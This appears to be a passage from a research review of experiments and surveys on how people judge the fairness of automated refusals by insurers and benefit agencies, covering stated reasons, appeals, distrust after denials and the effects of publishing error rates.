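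*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found that German participants preferred human decisions. The 4,250 participants read official letters about a refugee's request to move, a daycare place and a university application. Some letters had an official's signature, and others stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, the automated ones scored about 0.6 points lower on a 7-point scale.

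The findings may conflict because Choi and Chao's participants imagined losing to a colleague whom the manager might have favoured, while the German participants judged how public authorities had treated strangers. A patient who thinks an insurer's doctors are under pressure to refuse may react more like Choi and Chao's participants.

### Reasons and the right to appeal

Reasons made a large difference in the German experiment. The table shows how much each kind raised the fairness rating compared with a letter that gave none:

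| What the letter said | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why this applicant was refused | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When decisions came with individual reasons, the gap between human and automated decisions shrank to about 0.2 points. An automated letter that explained the refusal scored higher than a signed letter that didn't.

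The first row of the table is less encouraging. The sentence about regulations contains nothing the applicant could check, yet it raised the ratings nearly half as much as a full explanation when a human had decided, and a quarter as much when a computer had. Henning and Langenbach also didn't test false reasons. A specific but untrue reason might have raised the ratings as much as a true one.

The right to appeal also seems to help. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge a bank's refusal to lend to a fictional applicant. Participants rated the procedure as clearly fairer when the applicant could contest the decision. Having a person check the algorithm's work made no detectable difference to these ratings. Even with an appeal, participants felt the applicant had little say, and their average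 ratings on this question were below zero on a scale from −3 to 3.

In the British benefits experiment, however, telling participants that claimants could seek redress did not significantly change their willingness to let software decide. These results are compatible, because people can think an appeal makes a procedure fairer and still not want software to decide.

Winning therefore mattered more than the procedure in the one experiment that directly compared the two. But most people who need a procedure to be fair have already lost. Among people judging refusals, individual reasons raised ratings by about as much as failing lowered ratings in the experiment with online workers, though this comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions.

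### What people do when they lose trust

There is little good evidence on how distrust changes behaviour, and most of it is self-reported. Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* covers 4,589 privately insured adults surveyed between July and October 2025. Of those who reported a prior authorization denial in their household, 41 percent said it delayed care and 28 percent said a health problem got worse. But a denial can delay treatment even if the patient still trusts her insurer, so these figures don't isolate the effect of distrust.

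Refusals to pay for care that patients have already received are more informative, because the refusal can't delay that care. Even so, 30 percent of people who reported one said it delayed their healthcare. Some may have put off further care because they expected another refusal, and others because they could no longer afford it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

The Commonwealth Fund also held focus groups with 45 people. Mary, a participant in her 20s whose insurer had refused to pay for lab tests, didn't want to return to her doctor because she thought the insurer would probably refuse again. Her original problem remained unresolved. Some participants also lost trust in their doctors, particularly when someone had assured them that the insurer would pay. These accounts show that some patients avoid care after a denial, but not how often this happens.

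In the AMA survey, 79 percent of doctors said that patients abandon treatment because of difficulties with authorization. The figure doesn't measure how many patients do so, and many of them may have given up because of the paperwork rather than distrust.

Dong and colleagues suggest that people may stop applying for public benefits because they fear being falsely accused of fraud. They also cite earlier research in which people who lost trust in one agency's AI lost trust in other agencies' AI too. Nobody seems to have tracked whether wrongly refused claimants applied for less help afterwards.

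Choi and Chao did measure behaviour, but in a trivial task. They had 218 students click on dots, then told all of them that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more practice rounds. They told some students that an AI had made the judgement and others that a research assistant had. Students rated the AI as fairer, and those who gave higher fairness ratings tended to do better in the final round. This is weak evidence of how a patient would respond to losing her nursing care.

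Insurers could get much better evidence from their own records. Comparing the patients of strict and lenient reviewers could reveal harm to health, and it could also show whether the strict reviewers' patients later saw doctors less often about unrelated problems. If they did, that would suggest that denials deter people from seeking care, but the insurer would still need to ask them whether cost or distrust was the reason.

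Distrust can also protect people. In one of Choi and Chao's workplace experiments, participants who thought the decision-maker was fairer were more willing to accept an unfavourable decision. If a patient accepts a mistaken denial because she believes software is impartial, she won't appeal, and the denial will stand. An insurer that persuaded its members to trust its software could therefore receive fewer appeals without making fewer mistakes.

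### Whether openness raises trust

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 72 percent of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 thought it extremely or very important for their healthcare provider to tell them when AI is involved in their care. The question was about doctors, not insurers, and people who want this information won't necessarily trust the system more once they have it. In the German experiment, letters that disclosed automation scored lower than signed ones whatever reasons they gave, so an agency that cared only about its image would have a motive to put an official's signature on decisions made by software.

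None of these experiments tested whether giving applicants a named person to contact raises trust. In the loan study, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, some even when a person had already checked the decision. Many wanted the applicant to be able to discuss the decision with someone. People may care more about having someone listen to them than about having an employee they never meet check the decision.

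The effect of publishing error rates probably depends on how good the rates are. Wang and colleagues showed every worker some error rates, so they could not compare publishing them with withholding them. But workers gave lower ratings when the rates revealed bias, and this drop was about half a point larger when the organisation also published details of how its algorithm worked. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier studies, describes a similar result for explanations, which lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that outcomes were unequal and raised it when they showed that outcomes were equal. In the British benefits experiment, trust in the government fell as false rejections rose.

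Information about performance can therefore reduce trust in a bad system, as it should, while a signature or a stock sentence can make any system look better. Organisations with high error rates thus have a reason not to publish them, so regulators would probably have to require publication.

An agency could test its refusal letters by randomly sending each refused person one of two versions and having independent reviewers check a sample of the refusals for errors. The better version would lead more wrongly refused people to appeal without encouraging many hopeless appeals. If the agency instead asked people which letter seemed fairer, it might choose one that merely assured them it had followed the regulations.
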